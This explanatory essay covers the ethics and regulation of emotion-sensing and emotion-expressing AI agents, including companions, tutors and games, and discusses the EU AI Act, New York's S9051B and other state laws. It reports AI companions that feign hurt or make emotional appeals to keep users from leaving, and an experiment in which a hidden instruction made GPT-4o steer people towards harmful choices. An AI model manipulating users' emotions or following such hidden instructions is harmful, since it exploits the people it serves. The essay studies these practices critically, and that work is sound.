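The companion that acts hurt at goodbye resembles the Uber app described by Susser and colleagues, which asked drivers who tried to log out, "Are you sure you want to go offline?", and told them that demand was high. They consider Uber's misleading maps of passenger demand clearly manipulative, but think that some of its other tactics may not be. Similarly, a user may see that a companion is trying to keep him talking, and an extra minute of chat does him little harm, although losing sleep every night would. The indifference account gives the clearest objection, because the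 companion acts hurt to keep him there whether or not he has any reason to stay.

Susser and colleagues also require that somebody intend the influence to be hidden. The tests of companion apps' farewell messages could not establish what anyone intended, and an agent that learns by trial and error may find a tactic that its developers did not foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to deal with such cases, including holding designers responsible if they did not take enough care to prevent them. Klenk's account fits these agents best because it depends on what an influence is for. A companion that its developer trained to maximise the time users spend with it would be indifferent to the user's reasons even if everyone at the company meant well.

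Klenk suggests checking for indifference by comparing what the system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. With that aim, a tutor might say, "You skipped the working in three answers," and a companion would probably say good night. The more the actual and hypothetical responses differ, the more reason there is to suspect manipulation, though someone has to judge what the hypothetical response would have been.

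Even when a design is manipulative, it may not be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. This explains much of what people accept from films, teachers and friends. A pupil who logs in to learn fractions has not asked to feel guilty in the way that someone who buys a horror game has asked to be frightened.

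### Is a machine's display of emotion a lie?

Manipulation and deception can occur separately. The father who uses guilt may be telling the truth about his fears, and a toy robot that looks happy may deceive people without getting them to do anything.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against such displays in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He claimed that owners can gain much from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about what it is. In his view, people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and making these robots is unethical to the extent that it relies on or encourages the delusion. Telling owners that the dog is a machine would not fully answer the objection, because if their comfort depends on feeling loved, they have to put that fact out of mind to be comforted.

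Mark Coeckelbergh took a more favourable view in *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?* (2012). He argued that the charge of deception assumes that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions aren't real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He suggested that we may come to want emotional responses that suit the situation, whether or not they are authentic. People already accept this from one another to some extent. They don't usually accuse a tired nurse of lying for greeting a patient warmly. Coeckelbergh still advised designers to take present worries about deception seriously if they want people to trust their robots.

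An actor who weeps on stage doesn't deceive the audience, because everyone shares the pretence. Much the same is true for a player who enjoys a nervous companion in a horror game. Sparrow's argument applies better to a lonely owner whose comfort depends on being loved. Many users of language models fall between these cases. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that generative AI lets people experience technology as if it were human. They can have that experience without a false belief, just as viewers can fear a film monster without believing it is real, but it may make the pretence easier to forget.

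A machine's claims about itself are harder to defend than its smiles. Even so, a companion program that says "I missed you" may not be lying, since a liar has to intend to mislead. Klenk's 2024 article on generative AI compares such output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, or speech made without regard for truth. A company that instructs its companion to say this to every returning user has less of an excuse, because the company knows the claim is false.

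Even a user who knows that an agent is a machine may misunderstand the purpose of its emotional displays. Klenk's 2021 article argues that misleading people about one's intentions is also deception, so a companion could admit to being software and still deceive a user about why it encourages him to stay. The user may also overestimate the agent's abilities. *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents* warns that an agent that responds to emotion may lead users to expect common sense it doesn't have, and that people tend to trust attractive agents, even unreliable ones.

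### What a user can agree to

People can agree to have their feelings changed, as they do when they buy a ticket to a sad film. Consent is harder with an agent, first because users may not know it is sensing anything. McDuff and Czerwinski point out that ordinary webcams can measure a person's pulse from a distance. People have much less control over their heartbeats than over their faces and voices, so they may find this kind of sensing more intrusive.

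Designers can tell people about the sensing at the start, as the Aalborg researchers did before anyone steered their spaceships. But a notice at the start can't list every change the agent will later try to bring about. Asking permission each time would give the user more control, but it would ruin many of the effects, such as a scare in a game, which would not be very frightening if the player had just agreed to it.

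The cigarette example suggests a compromise. Smokers don't need to understand how a warning picture works as long as its purpose is the one they assume. Similarly, a player could agree at the start to a purpose and a limit. For example, she might let the game scare her up to a certain intensity, but never to sell her anything. She could see afterwards what the game had done and turn the feature off. A new purpose would require new consent, even if the agent used the same voice and data.

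Some subtle adjustments may work only if the user doesn't notice them, such as a voice that slows slightly over ten minutes to calm an angry caller. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks an influence is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour only because the person is unaware of it. Developers could test for this by explaining the technique to half of a group of users. If it calms both halves equally, it doesn't need to be secret. If it calms only the users who weren't told, it depends on their ignorance. Users might still agree to this in advance, as patients in drug trials agree not to know which treatment they are getting. The agreement would have to say plainly that the agent will make changes they are not meant to notice.

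Consent may not always make manipulation acceptable. Klenk leaves this question open in the 2024 article on generative AI, while noting that some people might willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics. Klenk also describes a system that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so approval from someone who has talked to a persuasive companion every day for a year is weaker evidence than approval from a new user who understands what the companion will do.

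Children complicate this further. A parent can agree on a child's behalf, but a three-year-old may not share the pretence that makes an actor's tears honest. Klenk tolerates parents influencing small children without giving reasons, but this is harder to justify for a toy company, which lacks a parent's responsibility and may earn more if the child grows attached. McDuff and Czerwinski worry that children could copy the emotional habits of an agent that expresses feelings badly, or get used to being rude to agents and then be rude to people. Older pupils may understand what a tutor is doing but have no real choice about using it if the whole class has to. The ability to switch off the emotional features and keep the lessons would matter more for them than a parent's consent.

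### Facebook's experiment on its users

The best-known dispute about consent to emotional influence began with *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what these people wrote.

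People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand than a comparison group. People who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand. Both effects were tiny (d of about 0.02), but Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even smaller effects would add up across a network of Facebook's size. However, people may have matched the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone's mood changed.

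The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. Nobody told the users about the experiment or gave them a chance to opt out. After public criticism, the journal published an expression of concern about both points.

Facebook's secrecy and indifference explain the criticism better than harm alone, because the average effect was so small. To find out what would happen, Facebook withheld posts that friends had written to tell people things. The experiment was also crude, applying the same rule to everyone in a group without checking how each person was reacting. An affective agent that talks to one person and adjusts to each answer could have much more influence, and its users would learn just as little from a policy as general as Facebook's.

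### What people said they wanted

*Affective Conversational Agents* (Hernandez, Suh and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 745 employees of a large American technology company about 32 possible uses of conversational AI. For each use, the employees said whether they would like the agent to perceive their emotions, respond to them, or simulate emotions of its own.

| Ability | Average share who wanted it |
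|---|---|
| Perceive the user's emotions | 66% |
| Respond to them | 62% |
| Simulate its own emotions | 35% |

People therefore wanted an agent to notice and respond to feelings far more often than they wanted it to act as though it had feelings. Their preferences also depended on the use. About 84 percent wanted at least one of these abilities in an agent that wrote personal emails, but only about half did in one that helped with coding. When Hernandez and colleagues asked respondents to describe the best uses in their own words, 20 percent mentioned coaching or parenting and 4 percent mentioned entertainment and games. For the worst uses, 17 percent mentioned situations that call for authentic emotion or human contact, 7.5 percent mentioned privacy or security, and 6 percent mentioned marketing and customer service, where they feared manipulation.

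These answers are now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the respondents had used conversational AI for less than six months, about 70 percent were men, and 56 percent worked in software development or engineering. The survey's examples of "responding" were messages of congratulation and sympathy. It had no question about whether people wanted an agent to choose a feeling for them and steer them towards it, so a yes in 2023 did not show support for customised affect transitions.

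### A record of what moves a person

To customise its influence, an agent has to record what worked. The storytelling character at Disney Research, for example, kept count of each user's reactions to each emotion it displayed. Over time, such an agent builds an emotional profile of the user, a set of estimates of how likely each action is to move that person from one feeling to another.

Such a profile is more revealing than a diary of moods. A diary might show that a pupil was anxious on Tuesday, while the profile would show what makes him anxious and what he will do to make it stop. Anyone who has the profile can choose a target and look up the action most likely to produce it:

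best action = the action with the highest P(target feeling | current feeling, action)

The numbers don't restrict which emotion someone can target. A tutor could use them to turn frustration into curiosity, but an advertiser could also use them to make contented people envious.

McDuff and Czerwinski describe how part of such a record could be used innocently, to help people understand what triggers their emotions. They note that advertisers already measure audiences' emotional reactions to different versions of a commercial. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about teenagers as young as 14. According to the report, Facebook could tell from the teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could use this to target them. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was only meant to help marketers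 understand how people express themselves. Susser and colleagues think such targeting, if it happened, would undoubtedly be manipulative, because few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment.

An employer could also use an emotional profile. Uber's app told some drivers how close they were to earning a round sum, which Susser and colleagues describe as an attempt to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. Uber didn't need an emotional profile to send that message. But suppose a company trained its staff with a tutor that recorded who worked late after a disappointed sigh and who needed praise. A manager with access to that record could put the same pressure on each of them in the office, using information they had supplied while trying to learn a new job.

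In a school, a note that a pupil gives up after two minutes of confusion could help next year's teacher, or it could keep him out of an advanced class. The note might also be wrong. Detectors often mistake concentration for annoyance, so a child who frowns when he thinks could acquire a long record of frustration he never felt. He would have difficulty disputing it, because he might be the only person who knew what he had felt.

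An AI tutor can avoid much of this risk by storing less data about pupils' emotions. It must detect a pupil's current frustration to adjust its next question, but it rarely needs a record of how he felt months ago. Deleting old records would make the tutor's influence less personal. It is not known whether this would also make that influence less effective, since nobody has yet shown that customised plans work better than general ones.

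## What do laws and developers' rules allow?

Lawmakers have mostly regulated affective agents one part at a time. The European Union restricts software that senses emotion, New York will soon restrict what chatbots can express to children, and other American states limit companies' tactics for keeping young people talking. A tutor that detects frustration in pupils' voices could therefore be illegal in a Paris school but legal in a Buffalo one. New York's rules could instead prohibit a tutor from telling pupils it is proud of them, which could be legal in Paris.

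### Sensing emotion at school and at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban applies to companies that sell systems for these settings and to the schools and employers that use them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission gives two reasons for the ban in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The first is that pupils and workers have less power than the institutions that would be watching them. The second is that the science of inferring emotions is in serious doubt, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

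The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. On the Commission's reading, this includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of written words. A tutor may therefore conclude that a pupil is frustrated because he typed "I hate fractions", but not because he sighed. A voice tutor that transcribed his speech and analysed only the words would probably also fall outside the ban, but a developer could not be certain, because the Commission's example is of written text.

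The table applies this reading to systems that researchers have tried in teaching, supposing that a European school required its pupils to use them.

| System | What it reads | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Software that rates typed messages, as researchers did with PyTutor's | Words | Outside the ban |
| MathBuddy | Words and face | Banned because of the webcam |
| Supportive AutoTutor | Conversation, posture and face | Banned |
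| ITSPOKE | Voice, for signs of uncertainty | Banned if uncertainty counts as an emotion |

Lawyers still disagree about the definition of biometric data. Under European data protection law, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act calls for reading its own definition in light of that narrower one. The Commission did not adopt the narrower definition. If a court did, many emotion detectors would fall outside the ban, because a program can detect that someone sounds angry without being able to identify the speaker.

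The ban's distinction between voice and text makes more sense as a protection of privacy than as a response to inaccuracy, because a pupil has more control over what he types than over how his voice sounds. Text analysis also makes serious mistakes, such as confusing the fear in a story with the feelings of the person telling it, so a ban based only on unreliability should cover both.

The Commission says that software may detect a smile, but concluding that the person is happy is emotion recognition. Tiredness and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so a system can warn a driver who is falling asleep. The ban covers inferring interest or attention in students and boredom in employees, which suggests that a tutor could not listen for boredom in students either. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods or systems that detect emotions only as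 a secondary function.

Whether the ban applies also depends on who chose the software. In the European Commission's example, the ban doesn't cover someone who independently uses a language-learning app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. A child could therefore use the app legally at home if her parents bought it, but not if her teacher assigned it. The Dutch data protection authority also takes the ban to cover distance learning.

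There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads them narrowly. A school could use emotion recognition to assist an autistic student, but not to monitor students' wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with their learning, even with good intentions. A tutor's developer could not claim an exception by arguing that frustrated pupils learn less. The Commission also allows emotion recognition in role-play for trainee actors and teachers, as long as the results can't affect their grades or certificates.

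### Sensing emotion everywhere else

The AI Act allows games and companion apps to infer emotions from voices and faces but classifies such systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to meet requirements such as technical documentation and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the ban on such systems in schools and workplaces. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market by the new date will have to comply only if their developers substantially modify them afterwards. A studio could therefore avoid the requirements for years by releasing its emotion-sensing game by that date and not substantially modifying the system.

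Heart-rate games will probably count as high-risk too. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that draft guidance from the Commission put smartwatch software in this category if it uses data such as heart rate to detect feelings. A game in which shouting makes an attack stronger would not be recognising emotions if it measured only loudness, but it would be if it classified the player as angry.

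Since 2 August 2026, anyone who operates an emotion recognition system in the EU has had to tell the people exposed to it, including children, that it is in use. The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and given by the time they first encounter the system. It is required even if the software analyses a recording later. For computer games, the European Commission (2026) suggests a pop-up before the game starts, telling players that it records their faces to capture their emotions.

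The notice does not have to explain what the sensing is for, although data protection law may require that separately. A player could learn that a horror game reads her face without learning that it will use her fear to decide when to offer her a better weapon. The duty also covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A companion app that infers from typed messages that someone is lonely does not have to disclose this under the rule, though the Act does require chatbots to make clear that they are AI.

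### Influence that causes serious harm

The AI Act also bans some manipulation, in every setting and whatever data the system uses. The ban applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

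This definition draws on several of the philosophers' accounts of manipulation. The ban typically covers hidden influence, but the European Commission says it can also cover influence that people notice and can't resist, as perhaps happened to the guilty daughter in Barnhill's example. The ban extends to tactics that a system learns from its training data or from rewards, so a company that trains agents by trial and error can't avoid it just because nobody intended the manipulation. But the ban also requires significant harm, so it excludes a great deal that Klenk would call manipulative.

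The Commission gives two examples of companion apps that could look identical at release but are treated differently, largely because of the harm they may cause. The first uses emotional cues and humanlike features to make people dependent, with possible effects such as suicidal behaviour, and could fall under the ban. The second uses affective computing to be more appealing and keep people more engaged, but it is legal because it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

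A regulator would need evidence of harm to tell them apart, and the month-long Oxford trial shows how hard that evidence could be to get. People became more attached to a warm AI than to a cold one, but their emotional health was no different on average. A farewell message that keeps someone talking for another minute would be even harder to ban, unless the regulator could show that the extra minutes add up to harm. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate, and that regulators can sometimes consider effects on particular people instead of an average person. A case about a vulnerable user who had spent months with a companion would therefore be more likely to succeed.

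The Commission also says that a company may analyse customers' emotions to give them better support if they know about it. But it considers it manipulation if the company secretly detects when someone is most likely to buy and then offers a more expensive product. In its view, even subliminal techniques for learning a language are not manipulative if the app is open about them and the learner freely agrees. The same reasoning seems to allow a voice that gradually slows to calm a caller, if the caller has agreed to changes he might not notice.

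A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards a child for increasingly dangerous climbing, and an AI that simulates human emotions in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment. Because anyone can be lonely, loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, and a lonely adult has to rely on the general ban.

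European consumer law may be more useful against milder tactics, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. But it covers consumers' dealings with businesses, so it is better suited to a companion that pressures someone into renewing a subscription than to one that makes a user feel guilty.

### What a chatbot may express to a child

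New York's S9051B restricts the expression of emotion directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not provide to users under 18. They include outputs that

- suggest that the chatbot is human or alive, or that it experiences human emotions
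- state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- present something as the chatbot's own opinion, or make an emotional appeal
- flatter the user
- ask about or discuss the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote or said.

The list also covers features that concern sexual material, self-harm, drug use, and encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid getting help from adults. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

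Although the bill refers to "companions", it covers generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts its responses, which describes most AI tutors. It does not exempt education. It does exempt systems that only provide "research or technical assistance" and cannot discuss anything else. A tutor that could discuss only mathematics might qualify, but a court could decide that teaching a child fractions is neither research nor technical assistance.

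If the law does cover the tutor, its wording seems to lead to these results:

| What the tutor says to a pupil | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm proud of you." | Barred | It suggests a human emotion |
| "You're a mathematical genius." | Barred | It is flattery |
| "You found the common denominator without a hint." | Allowed | It describes the work |
| "You seem frustrated. Is everything all right?" | Probably barred | The pupil had not mentioned his feelings |
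| "That does sound annoying", after he writes "I hate this" | Probably allowed | It responds directly to what he wrote |
| "Would you like a hint or a different problem?" | Allowed | It does not mention feelings |

The bill covers what a chatbot outputs and how it uses personal information, with no general ban on sensing emotion. A tutor could therefore detect a sigh and choose an easier problem, as long as it didn't talk about frustration that nobody had mentioned. This would avoid unwanted sympathy, but detectors are often wrong, and the tutor couldn't use the simplest check, which is to ask the pupil how he is getting on. The program that Klein and colleagues built in the 1990s began by asking players how frustrated they were, and a modern version for children might break the law by doing the same.

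Some of the wording may cover more than was intended. Read literally, it would treat a program that called itself a pupil's tutor as implying a professional relationship or an authority figure's role. The list also includes using information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. Including this would protect children by stopping a tutor from building up emotional profiles of them. It might also stop the tutor from remembering that a pupil gives up easily, depending on whether that counts as a personal matter.

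Games face a similar problem, because the bill covers claims to be a "fictional individual or character" with human emotions and has no exemption for fiction. A language-model companion that tells a 15-year-old it is scared of the dark would seem to break the rule, even if the player knows this is part of a story. A character that speaks only lines written by a person would not, because it isn't generative AI.

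Adults can still have a companion that claims to love them, but companies will have to check their age before providing it. A user's own statement of age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies must offer at least two ways of checking, one of which either doesn't need a government identity document or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. They must delete the age data immediately after the check, with limited exceptions. Some companies may find it easier to remove the emotional features for everyone.

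### The case for the New York law, and the doubts

The bill's sponsors argued for it mainly by citing deaths. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's office says that companion chatbots have led to tragic outcomes and that the bill targets the ways they create emotional connections with minors (the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*). Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). At the signing, Governor Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had confided in a chatbot before killing himself. Hochul said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends (LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth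 AI chatbot safety bill*).

The Assembly passed the bill unanimously, despite what Bores called significant opposition from technology and business groups. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said several of the categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). The case of the frustrated pupil illustrates this problem, because a good teacher often responds to something a child hasn't quite said, and the bill does not make clear how far a "direct response" can go.

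The attorney general can issue rules clarifying the terms, and could specify that a tutor may ask whether a pupil wants a break. Until then, cautious developers will probably make their products blander than the law requires. That may be a small loss, since there is little evidence that a warmer tutor teaches better.

The deaths are a strong argument for only some parts of the law. A chatbot that encourages suicide or tells a child to keep secrets from adults is dangerous whether or not it claims to have feelings. The rules against claimed emotions also assume that a child who is attached to a chatbot is more likely to confide in it and trust what it says. This is plausible, but the Oxford trial, which showed that warmth increases attachment, included only adults. Researchers have not yet measured the risk in children, though legislators might reasonably have preferred acting to waiting.

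### Keeping users from leaving

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by the summer of 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to sources of help. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The New York law in this comparison is an earlier one that S9051B adds to.

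Telling users that they are talking to a machine is unlikely to make its appeals to stay much less effective when they say goodbye. The participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments knew that Jessie was a chatbot, and the appeals still kept them talking.

Ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection. Tobey and colleagues report that these protections generally include reasonable measures against emotional dependency and against manipulative ways of increasing engagement, such as offering points or rewards, as well as tools for parents to manage screen time and privacy. Connecticut is stricter and bars a company from offering a companion to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This makes the company responsible for what its product could do, and a developer can hardly rule out every harmful reply from a language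 model.

California's SB 243, already in force, requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Such a reminder might help a teenager who has lost track of time, but it doesn't stop a character from objecting when she tries to leave after twenty minutes. A stronger California law, signed in September 2026, requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News. Gluck told LaCasse that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour.

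New York's list gives companies clearer instructions in the easy cases, while California's audits could catch a harmful tactic that no legislator had thought of. For example, a companion that tells a 14-year-old "Please don't leave, I need you!" makes an emotional appeal and claims a human feeling, so New York's list would bar the message. But the line that kept people talking longest in the experiments, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", expresses no emotion and gives no opinion. The bill's only rule about engagement applies when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, which this line does not obviously do. An auditor who measured how long children stayed after saying goodbye would be more likely to notice it.

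Most of these extra protections apply only to users under 18. States can still use their general consumer laws on behalf of adults, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Rules that developers set for themselves

Voluntary rules can apply to users of any age. In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 7014, on ethical considerations for systems that emulate empathy. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance. The constitution also allows Claude to support someone who depends on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help. In late 2025, OpenAI added a section to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, to discourage its models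 from behaviour that could contribute to users' isolation or emotional reliance.

These rules let the model respond to the situation, so it can act more like a good friend than it could under a ban on emotional questions. They are also harder to enforce than a ban, because a user can't easily tell whether a model is following them and a company can rewrite them. Other companies build products on these models and add their own instructions. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction was enough to make GPT-4o steer people towards harmful choices. Anyone assessing a companion or tutor therefore has to test the finished product, whatever the rules for the underlying model.

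### Safeguards a designer can build

The European Commission encourages companies whose systems might manipulate people to be open about how the systems work and to give users control over them. Designers can build specific features to follow this advice, but researchers have tested some much more than others.

The evidence is strongest for a plain goodbye, because people in the Jessie experiment left much sooner after a neutral farewell than after a manipulative one. This shows that a plain goodbye makes it easier to leave, but not that people are better off afterwards. Developers can check their own products for manipulative farewells by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit, which the wellbeing app Flourish passed.

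Designers can also limit which feelings an agent may try to evoke and how strongly it may express its own. The first limit might allow a tutor to encourage interest or calm but never guilt. No trial with real users has tested such a limit in any of the planning systems described earlier, and Keerthana and Gupta's cap on emotional harm is only a proposal. In the Oxford trial, which tested something close to the second limit, a colder AI reduced attachment but also lifted people's mood a little less.

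Visible sensing means showing users when an agent is reading their feelings, and ideally what it thinks they feel. MathBuddy misread its users often enough that a display during the lesson would give them many chances to correct it. The Aalborg spaceship showed its reading through emoji, and people responded by performing for it. Neither study compared visible sensing with hidden sensing, so neither shows whether a display protects users. For children in New York, a label reading "frustrated" might itself count as unsolicited content about their emotions. Designers could let pupils open the display when they want to.

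An off switch should stop the emotion sensing and leave the game or lesson working. Experiments with games suggest that users would often lose little by turning sensing off, because it rarely worked better than other ways of adjusting the game. But researchers decided who got which version, so the experiments did not test how many people would choose to turn sensing off, or whether pupils would feel free to do so if their teacher could see.
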